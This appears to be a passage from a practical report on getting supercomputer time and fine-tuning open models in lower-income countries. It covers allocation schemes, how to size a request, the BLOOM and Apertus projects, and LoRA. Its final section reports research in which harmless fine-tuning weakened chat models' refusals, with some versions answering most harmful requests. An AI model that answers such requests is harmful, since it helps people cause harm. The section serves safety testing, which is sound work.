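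Both American schemes are changing. The award that pays for ACCESS ends in 2027, and in September 2026 the National Science Foundation gave $35 million to set up a NAIRR Operations Center, according to Allen and Taufer. The NAIRR pilot had supported about 900 teams in two and a half years. Anyone planning a 2028 project with an American partner should ask which scheme will exist by then.

South Africa's Centre for High Performance Computing (CHPC) in Cape Town is the most open of the schemes compared here. Janse van Rensburg (2023) explains in *An Untapped Opportunity for Humanities and Social Sciences?* that it serves South African universities, companies and public bodies, and African countries that belong to the Southern African Development Community or are partners in the Square Kilometre Array radio telescope. Ghana and Kenya qualify as telescope partners. According to Christoffels (2025)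 in *High-Performance Computing in South Africa*, the centre's other African partners have run 55 active research programmes and used 174 million core-hours (a core-hour is one processor core running for one hour). That is about 12% of all the hours used, if the partners' figure and the total cover the same years.

Brazil's Santos Dumont supercomputer is at the National Laboratory for Scientific Computing in Petrópolis, near Rio de Janeiro. The oil company Petrobras largely funded an upgrade that added several hundred newer chips, including H100s. The project leader usually has to work at a Brazilian institution, so a group in Asunción or La Paz would need a colleague at one to apply.

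| Scheme | What it offers | Time to approval | Who can lead a project |
|---|---|---|---|
| EuroHPC Playground | A small allocation for testing | 2 working days | Companies in eligible countries |
| EuroHPC Fast Lane | Up to 50,000 GPU-hours over one to three months | 4 working days | Companies in eligible countries |
| EuroHPC Large Scale | More than 50,000 GPU-hours over up to a year | After one of two cut-off dates a month | Companies in eligible countries |
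| ACCESS | Credits for a choice of machines | Days for the smallest tier, months for the largest | Researchers at US institutions |
| NAIRR | GPU time and other AI resources | Depends on the call | Researchers at US institutions |
| CHPC | Time on a large processor cluster and 30 GPUs | Depends on the request | South African institutions and academics in partner countries |
| Santos Dumont | Time on H100s and other chips | Depends on the call | Researchers at Brazilian institutions |

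A university in Dhaka or Lima can't lead an application to any of these. Its best chance is to find a partner who can, such as a former supervisor in Lyon or a co-author in Texas. They should agree in writing on who decides how to spend the hours and who keeps the trained weights, because the allocation will belong to the partner and may end if the partner changes jobs. India's subsidised GPU pool is open mainly to users in India.

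### Finland's offer to South African researchers

In October 2026, Finland offered to help South African researchers use LUMI, one of Europe's most powerful supercomputers, which the Finnish state company CSC runs in Kajaani. *A Finnish supercomputer could help close South Africa's AI computing gap* (van Rooyen, 2026) reported the offer on 29 October, along with a warning about that gap from the Council for Scientific and Industrial Research, which administers CHPC. *Finland Offers South African Researchers a Route to Lumi Supercomputer* (Whitehead, 2026) reported that there was still no deal on 1 November.

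The next obvious occasion for progress on the offer was the visit of Finland's trade minister, Ville Tavio, to South Africa from 23 to 26 November. He brought seven companies, mainly from mining, recycling and digital services. *Finland and South Africa strengthen bilateral trade and business ties* (Smith, 2026) describes two business seminars and visits to Nokia, a university timber laboratory and a platinum research centre, but no agreement on computing. By early December, the offer seems to have produced nothing that a South African researcher could apply for.

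Finland could probably give South Africans hours on LUMI from its own share, although South Africa is not on EuroHPC's list. EuroHPC allocates half of LUMI's time, and the countries that paid for the machine allocate the rest by their own rules, according to Lappalainen's *LUMI for Business*. Finland owns a quarter of the capacity, according to the long-time head of Finland's CSC in an interview in Scientific Computing World, *CSC’s Kimmo Koski on scaling supercomputing from Cray X-MP to LUMI*. A country can also buy in, as the Netherlands did when it became the eleventh member of the consortium and got a national share, according to IT4Innovations' *The Netherlands joins the LUMI consortium*.

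Until there is a signed agreement, a team in Pretoria would do better to look for a Finnish co-applicant than to wait.

### Choosing a call

Most schemes have calls for applications of different sizes, and applicants should start with a small one even if they need a large allocation. IT4Innovations' *How to access European supercomputers in 2026* lists Benchmark Access for measuring how a program performs on a machine, Development Access for adapting and debugging it, Regular Access for large projects and Extreme Scale Access for the largest. There is also a call for AI projects in science and in EU-funded collaborations.

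The three tracks in the table are open only to industry and belong to the AI Factories, centres that EuroHPC has built around supercomputers suited to AI. Small AI companies get time for free, and the tracks can use up to 30% of EuroHPC's share, according to the ADR Association (2025), a European industry group. A startup in Tunis or Belgrade can therefore get an answer in days, while a university in the same city has to use the scientific calls.

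GPU-hours are not comparable between machines. Here are the GPU-hours that the 7-billion-parameter model costed earlier would take on four types of chip, assuming each runs at 40% of its peak 16-bit speed.

| Chip | Peak, trillion FLOP a second | GPU-hours for the run | Share of the run that 50,000 GPU-hours would cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia V100 | 125 | 467,000 | 11% |
| Nvidia A100 | 312 | 187,000 | 27% |
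| AMD MI250X, used in LUMI | 383 | 152,000 | 33% |
| Nvidia H100 | 989 | 59,000 | 85% |

EuroHPC JU's *Fast Lane Access to AI factories* sets the Fast Lane's limit at 50,000 GPU-hours without specifying a chip. That much time is worth about $137,000 on H100s at $2.74 an hour but only about $53,000 on LUMI. Each application covers a single system, so the choice of machine can matter more than the number of hours requested.

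On LUMI, each MI250X also appears to software as two GPUs, so a server with four of them shows eight. An applicant who multiplies eight by the job's hours will request twice as much GPU time as the job needs, and a reviewer who knows the machine will notice.

### Sizing the request

Suppose a startup in Tunis wants to use LUMI to continue pretraining a 7-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens of Tunisian Arabic and French. This takes 2.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. At a cautious 25% of peak speed, one of LUMI's MI250X GPUs does about 3.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP an hour, so the main run needs about 6,100 GPU-hours.

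| Item | GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| Main run | 6,100 |
| Three trials, each on a tenth of the text | 1,800 |
| Fine-tuning and testing | 500 |
| Restarts and failed jobs, at 15% | 1,300 |
| Total | 9,700 |

The startup should ask for 10,000 and show this table. It should also ask for about 2 terabytes of storage, because the text takes about 200 gigabytes and each full save of the model takes another 84 gigabytes.

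On LUMI, 10,000 GPU-hours do roughly as much work as 3,900 on an H100, which would cost about $10,600 to rent. If an engineer paid $2,500 a month spends two months on the application, the move to AMD chips and the final report, that $5,000 cancels nearly half the saving. A company with a working credit card might reasonably rent for a project this small. Shared machines save much more on projects of 50,000 GPU-hours and up, and they are also useful to institutions that can't pay a cloud provider.

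### The review and the wait

Reviewers judge whether the project is worthwhile and whether the program will run properly on the machine. The short industrial calls may check little more than eligibility and technical fit. For the technical part, the best evidence is a scaling test, which a test allocation can pay for:

1. Run the real training program for ten minutes on 8 GPUs and note the tokens processed per second. Suppose it is 18,000.
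2. Run it on 64 GPUs. Perfect scaling would give 144,000, and suppose the result is 115,000.
3. Divide the second by the first. The program keeps 80% of its speed per GPU, which is good enough to justify 64.
4. If the figure falls below about 60%, ask for fewer GPUs over a longer period, or fix the program before applying.

Applicants should also specify which software the program needs, how often it saves its progress and where the data come from. Reviewers often reject a proposal because it lacks a scaling test or requests a total computing time that doesn't match the plan, and both mistakes are easy to avoid.

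The wait for computing time ranges from two working days for EuroHPC's Playground to several months. Sigma2 (2026), which manages Norway's national supercomputers, allocates time in six-month periods that start in April and October, so a team that misses the deadline can be delayed by half a year. According to EuroHPC, Large Scale applicants get two cut-off dates a month, so those who just miss one wait only a couple of weeks for the next.

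According to CHPC's user portal, the leader of a research programme registers it, applies for core-hours and manages how the members use them. Only members of an approved programme can have accounts on the cluster. Each GPU-hour uses about 40 core-hours of the programme's allocation.

Computing time comes with obligations. EuroHPC's AI Factory users, for example, have to acknowledge the supercomputer in their publications, take part in events that publicise the results and submit a report when the allocation ends. Keeping a log of jobs and GPU-hours from the first day will help a team report what the time produced, and a record of finishing promised work will help its next application.

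### The job queue

Shared supercomputers limit how long one job can run and how many GPUs one user can hold. On Taiwan's Taiwania 2, ordinary jobs can run for up to 24, 48 or 96 hours depending on the queue, and a user can hold up to 40 GPUs, or 80 in the 96-hour queue, according to TWCloud's *Queues and compute resources*. Singapore's ASPIRE 2A stops ordinary GPU jobs after 24 hours, according to NSCC Singapore's *Queue Structure*.

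The 7-billion-parameter run takes about 38 days on 64 H100s, so it has to be split into many jobs. If each job loses half an hour to starting up and saving, the run needs 40 jobs under a 24-hour limit and 10 under a 96-hour limit. Waiting 12 hours between jobs would add almost 20 days under the 24-hour limit and four and a half days under the 96-hour limit.

Most schedulers let a user submit the next job in advance, to start when the current one ends, so part of the wait in the queue overlaps with the training. The program has to save its state shortly before the time limit and find the latest save when it restarts. This is worth testing with a 30-minute limit, to check that the model's error continues smoothly from one job to the next. For a long run, the centre may agree to reserve a group of servers for weeks.

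A cap on GPUs per job can rule out a project even when a user has enough total GPU-hours for it. CHPC has 30 V100s, with a lower combined peak speed than four H100s. Running at 35% of peak, all 30 could train a model the size of Pythia-1B in about 16 days. But CHPC appears to limit each job to four GPUs, since Christoffels lists its GPU queues as gpu_1, gpu_2 and gpu_4, and four V100s would take about four months. CHPC is therefore a good place to fine-tune a small model but not to pretrain one.

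### BLOOM on France's Jean Zay

BLOOM, the 176-billion-parameter model whose emissions Luccioni and colleagues measured, came from BigScience, a research collaboration that the company Hugging Face coordinated. The French state gave the project computing time worth an estimated €3 million on Jean Zay, a public supercomputer near Paris. More than a thousand people from over 60 countries took part, and most of them worked in places whose institutions could never have applied for time on Jean Zay themselves.

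The team designed the model around its grant of 384 A100s for 18 weeks, about 1.16 million GPU-hours, and ran small experiments beforehand to decide how best to use them. Training ran for 118 days, from March to July 2022, and used 1.08 million GPU-hours, or 93% of the grant. It averaged about 32% of the chips' peak speed.

BigScience's paper on BLOOM reports one or two GPU failures a week. The project had four spare servers and the software saved its progress every three hours, so these failures wasted only 1% to 2% of the run. A software bug that froze the program and a full disk caused longer stoppages, of five to ten hours each. Hugging Face assigned more than half a dozen full-time employees to the training, and engineers from Nvidia, Microsoft and the French centre helped. A grant application that budgets for GPU-hours but not for the salaries of such people leaves out a large part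 of what made BLOOM work.

BLOOM was good for an open model in 2022, but BigScience reported that it was roughly level with the original GPT-3 on English tests and behind newer models. Its training text covered 46 human languages, but Swahili made up only about 0.02% of it, and Wolof and Luganda far less, so BLOOM was less capable in African languages than its language list would lead a reader to expect.

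BLOOM was also too large for the amount of text it was trained on. A rule of thumb that DeepMind researchers published the month training began called for about 20 tokens per parameter, and BLOOM had about two. The same compute would have suited a model of about 57 billion parameters trained on 1.1 trillion tokens, three times as much text as the team used. A team with a fixed allocation should work out how large a model its text can support before committing to a large one.

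### Apertus on Switzerland's Alps

EPFL and ETH Zurich, two Swiss universities, developed the Apertus language model with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, which runs Alps, a supercomputer with more than 10,000 Nvidia GH200 chips. They released it in September 2025 in two sizes, 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, along with the training code and the means to rebuild the training data. That data contains 15 trillion tokens of text in more than 1,800 languages, and about 40% of it is not in English.

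| | BLOOM | Apertus 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 A100 | 4,096 GH200 |
| Duration | 118 days | About 90 days |
| GPU-hours | 1.08 million | About 8.8 million |
| Training tokens | 366 billion | 15 trillion |
| Electricity, chips only | 433 MWh | About 5,000 MWh |

The Apertus team's estimates of time and electricity are for a run on a system that already works. Getting Alps to that point took longer. The team's technical report describes crashes caused by an Nvidia driver feature that moved data between the chip's two kinds of memory, and slowdowns caused by storage shared with other users. Engineers at the centre worked on these problems with the researchers, and more than a hundred people contributed to the project.

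The estimate of 8.8 million GPU-hours is twice what the cost formula gives for a model of this size at 40% efficiency, so it implies an efficiency of about 20%. Renting that much time at $2.74 an hour would cost about $24 million, so training even this model, which was modest by 2025 standards, was possible only because the state owned the machine.

On a set of general language tests, the 70-billion-parameter version of Apertus averaged 67.5%, against 67.3% for Meta's Llama 3.1 of the same size and 69.8% for Alibaba's slightly larger Qwen2.5. Apertus was weaker at mathematics and programming, and all these models are now old. The smaller Apertus averaged 65.8%, less than two points below the larger one, with about a ninth of the computation. These tests are fairly easy, so the gap may be larger on hard tasks, but the small version is the sensible one for a clinic or school to try.

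A team without a national machine can benefit from both Apertus and BLOOM without repeating either project. Apertus 8B is a candidate for the test set described earlier because its licence allows commercial use, it runs on one GPU and it was trained on at least a little text in many languages that other models ignore. Its filtering code can also save months of work on a smaller corpus. BLOOM is an example of how people in ineligible countries can join large projects, since volunteers there collected text, wrote tests and learned how a long training run works. Neither project shows that a country should train a model from scratch, because France and Switzerland already had the machines, engineers and electricity when they started.

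### How allocations go wrong

Some programs will not run on LUMI because much AI software was written for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and LUMI has AMD GPUs. PyTorch, the toolkit that most researchers use, works on both. Problems usually come from add-ons with hand-written CUDA code, such as libraries that compress a model to save memory. An hour on a test allocation is enough to find out whether the installation fails or the program runs at only a few percent of the chip's peak speed. The AMD chips themselves are capable. The Allen Institute for AI trained an early 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo once on LUMI and once on Nvidia chips, with nearly the same results.

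The work of moving to AMD will also remain useful after the current machine. LUMI's successor, LUMI-AI, will use AMD's MI430X chips and should have ten times LUMI's AI capacity, according to *AMD to power Europe’s next-gen LUMI-AI supercomputer* (Gibson, 2026). CSC announced in August that it will serve both companies and academic researchers, in *Bull selected to deliver LUMI-AI supercomputer, powering next-generation AI workloads and beyond* (Kutilainen, 2026).

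Other programs fail because they need administrator rights, which shared machines don't give their users. South African students had this problem with software for CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, on CHPC's main cluster, Lengau. According to Christoffels, the proposed solution was a dedicated project on the centre's own cloud, where the software ran on a virtual machine in a November 2024 demonstration. In many cases, a team can avoid the problem by packaging the program and everything it needs in a single file, called a container, which it can build on a laptop before the allocation starts.

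Unused hours expire. At the University of Utah's CHPC (not the South African centre with the same initials), hours left at the end of a quarter can't be carried into the next. Groups that run out can continue only at the lowest priority, and on some clusters the system may stop their jobs to make room for others. A team with 50,000 GPU-hours for 90 days has to keep about 23 GPUs busy the whole time. If it spends the first month cleaning text, it needs 35, and after two months it needs 69, which it may not get from the queue. The team should have its training text ready before it applies, especially to a scheme that answers in four days.

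Few centres have enough staff to help every project. CHPC had about 35 employees in 2023 and had served 2,018 active users since 2016. Users abroad find it even harder to get help, and a doctoral student spending weeks on installation errors is a sign that nobody planned for support. Norway allocates expert support in person-hours, much as it allocates GPU time. Applicants should request support hours where a scheme offers them, and otherwise name the engineer who will do the work.

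Old machines can also be a security risk. In late May 2026, intruders broke into parts of Lengau and installed software that mined cryptocurrency. According to Mzekandaba (2026), in *Cause of breach on SA’s supercomputer revealed*, South Africa's science minister blamed weaknesses in the ageing system, some of whose parts their makers no longer fully support. CHPC had planned to finish installing a new processor cluster by June 2025, but in August 2026 the Parliament of South Africa still described Lengau as the country's flagship. Users can protect themselves by keeping a copy of their weights and data elsewhere and by checking their usage log every week. If hours disappear when nobody in the group ran a job, someone may have stolen an account.

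Some data can't legally be sent to a machine in another country. Before applying for time, a health ministry that plans to train on patients' records should find out whether those records can leave the country, because the legal review can take longer than the allocation lasts. If they can't, the ministry can often use the supercomputer to train on public text only, then bring the weights home and do the last stage of training on the restricted records. That stage is usually small enough for a few local GPUs.

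## Fine-tuning an open model on a few GPUs

If prompting alone leaves a model's test score too low, an institution can usually fine-tune the model on one to four GPUs. Whether the job fits depends mostly on how much memory it needs, which is easy to calculate before renting or borrowing GPUs.

### How much memory a job needs

Full fine-tuning changes every parameter in the model. For each parameter, the GPU stores four numbers: the parameter itself, its latest correction (the gradient), and two running averages kept by the optimizer, the software that applies the corrections. At 32 bits (4 bytes) each, these take 16 bytes per parameter. A model with 8 billion parameters therefore needs 128 GB, plus room for activations, the intermediate results of each batch of text. One H100 has 80 GB, so the job needs at least two.

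The weights alone are much smaller, at 16 GB in 16-bit form and 4 GB in 4-bit form.

Full fine-tuning can take less memory than 16 bytes per parameter. Orange's team fully fine-tuned its Wolof models, the largest with 14 billion parameters, on either two H100s or a single H200 with about 140 GB. At 16 bytes per parameter, the largest would have needed 224 GB, so the team must have stored some of the numbers at lower precision or kept them off the GPU.

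### How LoRA and QLoRA work

LoRA avoids most of this cost by leaving the original weights alone. A language model stores its weights in large tables, or matrices. For each matrix W, LoRA trains two thin matrices, B and A, and adds their product to W:

**W′ = W + BA**

1. Take a W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, which holds about 16.8 million numbers.
2. Choose a rank, the width of the thin matrices. At rank 16, B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns, so each holds 65,536 numbers.
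3. Add them up. LoRA trains 131,072 numbers, 0.8% of the original.

BA has the same shape as W, so it can change every weight, but only by combining 16 patterns. A higher rank allows a more complicated change. B starts at zero, so the model behaves exactly as before until training changes B. Most software also multiplies BA by a scaling factor, usually a setting called alpha, divided by the rank.

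Hu and colleagues introduced LoRA in 2021. In 2023, Dettmers and colleagues introduced QLoRA, which is LoRA with the frozen weights stored at 4 bits. QLoRA made it possible to fine-tune a 65-billion-parameter model on a single 48 GB GPU (*Learning from Mutants*, 2026). At 4 bits, the weights of a model that size take up about 33 GB, which leaves about 15 GB for everything else.

The table compares the three methods for an 8-billion-parameter model. It is based on an assumed 42 million trained parameters at rank 16, half the 84 million that Rimal and Rimal (2026) trained at rank 32 on Llama 3.1 8B in *Benchmarking Linguistic Adaptation in Comparable-Sized LLMs*.

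| Method | Frozen weights | Trained numbers and their records | Total before activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | none | 128 GB | 128 GB |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 16 GB | 0.7 GB | 17 GB |
| QLoRA, rank 16 | 4 GB | 0.7 GB | 5 GB |

Activations take more memory when the texts are longer or the GPU processes more of them at once. In *Toward Generalized Cross-Lingual Hateful Language Detection* (2026), fine-tuning a 14-billion-parameter model with LoRA took about 12 hours and used less than 15 GB of memory on one GPU. At 16 bits each, the weights alone would take 28 GB, so the team must have compressed them.

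If a job runs out of memory, the simplest fix is to process fewer examples at a time and add up their corrections before each update. *KrishokChat* (2026), which describes a Bengali farm-advice model, used batches of four and updated after every fourth batch. This gives close to the same result as a batch of 16 but holds only four examples in memory at a time. The job fitted on one 24 GB GPU, which the team used through Google's Colab service.

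LoRA also takes about a third less arithmetic than full fine-tuning, because it skips calculating a correction for each number in W. This doesn't always save time, so the saving in memory is more dependable. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026) timed both methods on H200s and found that each training step took almost as long with LoRA as with full fine-tuning.

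The trained adapter (the A and B matrices) is also small. The rank-16 adapter above takes 84 MB at two bytes per number. One server can load a single base model and switch between many adapters, so a government could run separate health, tax and farming versions on the same GPU.

### When LoRA matches full fine-tuning

*LoRA Without Regret*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, describes two conditions under which LoRA learns as well as full fine-tuning. The company tested ranks from 1 to 512 on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, trying many learning rates (the size of each update) for every setting.

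The first condition is that the adapters cover all the model's layers. Many older recipes adapt only the attention matrices, which control how the model relates words to one another. Attention-only adapters did worse than adapters on the other large matrices, even with the same number of trained parameters.

The second condition is that the adapter is large enough for the data. Two figures that Thinking Machines Lab cites allow a rough check: a network can store about two bits per parameter, and memorising ordinary training text takes about one bit per token.

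| Training data | Bits to memorise it | Rank 16 holds 84 million bits | Rank 64 holds 336 million bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 examples of 2,500 tokens | 12.5 million | Enough | Enough |
| Orange's Wolof data, 109 million tokens | 109 million | Slightly too small | Enough |
| 20 billion tokens of raw text | 20 billion | Far too small | Far too small |

The check overstates what an adapter needs, because a useful model doesn't have to memorise every word, but it helps explain an older result. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Frankle, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) compared adapters with full fine-tuning in programming and mathematics, using about 100,000 question-and-answer pairs and about 20 billion tokens of raw text. According to *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), which reviews such comparisons, adapters of rank 16 and 64 did worse than full fine-tuning on both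 kinds of data. Adapters of rank 256 matched it on the question-and-answer pairs but not on the raw text.

O'Neill and colleagues at the AI company Baseten ran the largest recent test, fine-tuning nine models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on four customers' tasks, using 5,000 examples each. Full fine-tuning had an equal or lower error on unseen examples in all 72 matched comparisons, but LoRA achieved a median of 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement. When an automated judge scored the answers, LoRA did as well or better. That judge had also selected the training examples, so its scores measure little beyond how well a model learned the task as the customer defined it.

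Stricter comparisons still show a small gap. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* describes a 2022 study that trained both methods by the same procedure and repeated each run 10 to 20 times. LoRA trailed by 0.7 to 1.9 percentage points on tasks with more than 1,000 examples. A gap of that size matters to a research group trying to set a record, but a clinic couldn't detect it on a 300-question test.

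Teaching a model a new language is the main case where LoRA may fall short. Lecorvé and colleagues chose full fine-tuning for Wolof because they consider LoRA good for adapting a model to a subject but less suited to adding a language, though they don't report a direct comparison. A team with one small GPU can reasonably try LoRA first, since a trial takes little compute.

### The procedure

1. **Choose a base model.** Run the institution's test set on several models that fit the available memory, and include specialised ones. For translating scientific text between English and African languages, *AfriScience-MT* found that NLLB-1.3B, a small fine-tuned translation model, beat every fine-tuned general open model. It came within one point of GPT-5.4 on a standard quality score in eight of 12 language directions.
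2. **Hold out the test examples.** Do this before preparing any training data, and set aside a second, smaller group, the validation set, for choosing settings. All the examples from one caller, patient or document should go in the same group, or near-copies will end up on both sides.
3. **Prepare and check the training examples.** Each should look like a real request, with the same instructions and attached documents, followed by the answer an expert would want. Remove names and phone numbers. A fluent speaker should read at least a random 200, and all of them if a wrong answer could hurt someone. New examples are worth more than repetition. When O'Neill and colleagues replaced two passes over 5,000 examples with one pass over 10,000, the error on unseen examples fell by 16% on average.
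4. **Set the rank and learning rate.** Rank 32 with an alpha of 32, on all layers, is a good start. In O'Neill and colleagues' tests, quality levelled off at rank 64 and was nearly as good at 32. Their best learning rate for LoRA was 0.001 for every model size, about 33 times the best rate for full fine-tuning, while Thinking Machines Lab found a ratio of about 10. Short trials at 0.0001, 0.0003 and 0.001 will show which suits the job. At 0.003, some runs ended up worse than the untouched model.
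5. **Train for one or two passes over the data.** Save the model several times along the way and measure its error on the validation set at each save.
6. **Compare the result with the alternatives.** Run the test set on the fine-tuned model, on the untouched model with the best available prompt, and on a commercial API with the same prompt. Grade the answers blind, as HelpMum, a Nigerian maternal-health organisation, did with its fine-tuned Llama models. Independent licensed physicians compared them with the original Llama without knowing which was which, according to *Evaluating Fine-Tuned and Base Language Models in Maternal and Vaccination Healthcare* (2026).
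7. **Run the safety checks.** Send about 200 harmful requests to the model before and after fine-tuning, half of them in the users' own language, and count how many it answers. Include some harmless questions on sensitive subjects, such as pesticide doses, to check that it hasn't started refusing those.

Beginners can follow Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to reproducing Thinking Machines Lab's settings in free software.

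### One job in GPU-hours and dollars

Uganda's agriculture ministry, in the earlier example, fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on 5,000 past answers in Luganda. With crop guides attached, each training example is about 2,500 tokens long.

1. Two passes over 5,000 examples of 2,500 tokens come to 25 million tokens.
2. LoRA takes about four FLOP per parameter per token instead of six. Four times 8 billion times 25 million is 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.
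3. Small fine-tuning jobs use chips poorly. O'Neill and colleagues measured from a few percent to a little over 10% of peak speed, partly because of how they had set up their software. At 10%, an H100 finishes in about two and a quarter hours.
4. At $2.74 an hour, one run costs about $6.

The whole project needs more than one run.

| Item | GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| Three full runs with different random seeds | 6.7 |
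| Six short trials, each a tenth of a full run | 1.3 |
| Writing and scoring test answers | 4.0 |
| Set-up and mistakes | 8.0 |
| Total | 20.0 |

Twenty GPU-hours cost $55 at $2.74 an hour and $71 at the higher advertised rate of $3.53. Checking 5,000 examples at one minute each takes 83 hours, which costs about $1,180 if the checker is paid $2,500 a month. A ministry trying to save money should therefore try to reduce checking time, for example by starting with answers its advisers have already approved.

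Buying training examples from a commercial model can cost more than the GPUs. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025) reports training more than 40,000 small adapters. In one experiment with a 4-billion-parameter model, each adapter cost under two cents to train. Generating 200 million tokens of training text for another experiment cost about $120.

### Wolof at Orange

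Orange had too little raw Wolof text for continued pretraining, so it taught its models the language through examples. Lecorvé and colleagues assembled 446,000 examples, totaling 109 million tokens. About 182,000 were French-Wolof sentence pairs. Most of the rest came from public collections of English instructions and dialogues, which the team translated with Google Translate. The team also included 44,000 English examples to preserve the models' ability to call outside software.

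The team trained the models on the examples for three passes. By the cost formula, this takes 18 H100 GPU-hours for an 8-billion-parameter model at 25% of peak speed, or 44 at 10%, which costs roughly $50 to $120. The experiments that led to the final recipe would have cost more, and the team says that having only one or two GPUs limited how many it could run.

After this stage, Lecorvé and colleagues tried two ways of preserving the models' original skills. One was further training on about 234,000 pairs of better and worse answers, almost all in English. The other was averaging the weights of the original and adapted models, with 40% from the original. Most of the improvement came from the first stage, and how much the other two helped depended on the size of the model.

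The evaluation was unusually thorough for a project on this hardware. Of its 63 tasks, 35 involved Wolof, and the others checked whether the model had become worse at anything else. In the blind comparison, speakers rated the 8-billion-parameter model's Wolof about as highly as that of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash. Its chance of winning was 59%, compared with 60% for each Gemini model. The gap was wider on correctness, where it scored 55% and the Gemini models scored 63% and 66%. The model had learned to write Wolof well but still made more mistakes than its commercial rivals, which is a reason for a customer-service line to attach the company's own documents to each question.

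### Nepali in Latin letters on two old GPUs

Rimal and Rimal, at Nepal Engineering College and Tribhuvan University, worked with much less computing power. Many Nepalis write Nepali online in Latin letters, with no fixed spelling, and the open models the team tested couldn't answer in this form. Llama 3.1 8B gave no response to six of ten sample questions, Mistral 7B produced blank lines or English, and Qwen3 8B replied only in English or in Devanagari, the script of formal Nepali.

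The team took 10,000 examples from an existing Nepali instruction set, used a program to convert them to Latin letters, and trained on 9,000 of them. It used QLoRA at rank 32 on two Nvidia T4s, cards with 16 GB of memory each. Each model took between eight and a half and just over nine hours to train. After training, all three models answered all ten questions in romanised Nepali, and Qwen3's answers had no errors.

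Rimal and Rimal report a total of 26 GPU-hours, but that is the elapsed time on a machine with two GPUs, so the true figure could be as high as 53. They report a batch size of 16, but their step count fits a batch size of eight, which suggests that the second GPU may have contributed little.

The result shows that a university department can teach an existing model to write in a neglected form of a language. The evidence that the model's answers are good is much weaker, because the automatic scores compare its text with machine-converted text from the same source, and the close reading covered only ten questions. The team tested the original models without instructions or examples, so good prompting might have narrowed the gap between them and the fine-tuned models. It also didn't test a commercial API.

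The score after fine-tuning is a better basis for choosing a base model than the size of the gain, because a model that starts lower has more room to improve. Rimal and Rimal also argue that the weakest base model can be the best one to adapt, since Llama improved most by one of their measures. But after training, Llama and Qwen3 were almost level on similarity of meaning, at 0.7511 and 0.7505, and Qwen3 led on the measures of matching words.

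Fine-tuned models of this size are already in public use. UlizaMama, a maternal-health assistant adapted from Llama 3, handles more than 12,000 queries a day in Kenya, according to *Demo*, a NeurIPS conference paper.

### Memorised examples

A model that trains too long on a small set starts to repeat it. The usual sign is that error on the training examples keeps falling while error on the validation set rises. In O'Neill and colleagues' tests with 5,000 examples, validation error was lowest by about the second pass and then rose steadily through the eighth, by 40% to 120% on the harder tasks. Rimal and Rimal's three models also did best at the end of the second pass.

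Validation error isn't a complete guide, because in O'Neill and colleagues' tests the judged quality of the answers held steady or rose through the eighth pass. By then, though, the models had become worse at following other instructions, so the extra passes were a poor choice for a service whose tasks might change.

A model also learns little from fine-tuning about things the examples never mention. *MIRAGE* (2025) tested models that identify plants, pests and diseases from farmers' photographs and questions. Fine-tuning didn't help with names missing from the training set, and the gains levelled off after four passes through the data. A test set should therefore include some crops or illnesses that the training examples leave out. If the model fails on those, giving it a reference document will probably help more than further training.

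Memorising is also a privacy risk. Before releasing a model, staff can give it the first half of each of 50 training examples and check whether it completes any of them word for word. If it produces a patient's details, they should remove those records and train again from the original model.

### Worse general ability

Fine-tuning improves a model on one task partly at the expense of others. O'Neill and colleagues scored each fine-tuned model on the other three customers' tasks, and every average was lower than the untouched model's, by 0.05 to 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1. On a test of following precise instructions, an untouched 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.78. After full fine-tuning, it scored 0.73 with two passes through the training data and 0.34 with eight. LoRA hurt performance about as much as full fine-tuning.

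Fine-tuning a model for one language can also make it worse in others. In *Continually Adding New Languages to Multilingual Language Models* (2025), a LoRA adapter for Swahili raised a model's Swahili score on a paraphrase test from 39 to 45, while its Thai score fell from 47 to 38. Random guessing would get about half the answers right on this test, so all four scores are poor. On a test of everyday reasoning, the average across five languages hardly changed. Still, a ministry that serves people in several languages should test the model in all of them after fine-tuning it for one.

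Damage to the model's other abilities can go unnoticed unless someone tests for it, so the before-and-after comparison should include 50 to 100 questions unrelated to the new task. If scores on those questions drop, the first remedies to try are making fewer passes over the training data, mixing in general examples, and averaging the old and new weights as Orange did. Developers can also accept the loss if the service does only one thing, or load the adapter only for the new task and use the original model for everything else.

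### Weakened refusals

Chat models learn to refuse dangerous requests late in their training, and fine-tuning on harmless data can partly undo this. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models using five ordinary datasets. In 84 of them, the share of harmful requests answered rose by at least ten percentage points. For Llama 3.1 8B, the effect depended heavily on the type of data.

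| Llama 3.1 8B | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.7% |
| LoRA on school maths problems or medical questions | 0.3% to 1.4% |
| LoRA on general instructions or coding | 34% to 59% |
| Full fine-tuning on general instructions or coding | 54% to 84% |

Each run used only 1,600 examples, none of which encouraged harm. A shorter run doesn't protect against the damage, much of which had appeared after 25 of the 200 training steps. Runs that differed only in their random seed typically gave results about five points apart, and sometimes as much as 26, so every model that might be deployed needs its own test.

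Narrow tasks seem safer, but fine-tuning on them can still weaken a model's refusals. School maths problems did so in one of Cao and colleagues' models, OLMo 2 13B. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports substantial damage from the same kind of data in Llama 3.1 8B, the model that was unharmed in the table. Different training settings probably explain the conflict. Cao and colleagues applied adapters only to the attention matrices, so an adapter on all layers, the better choice for quality, might weaken refusals more.

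Cao and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the models' internal states. The classifiers could still separate harmful requests from harmless ones in all 138 versions, including those that answered most harmful requests. Fine-tuning had preserved that distinction but weakened its effect on the answer. Mixing a few hundred examples of correct refusals into the training data could therefore plausibly repair much of the damage, though the team would have to repeat the safety test to find out.

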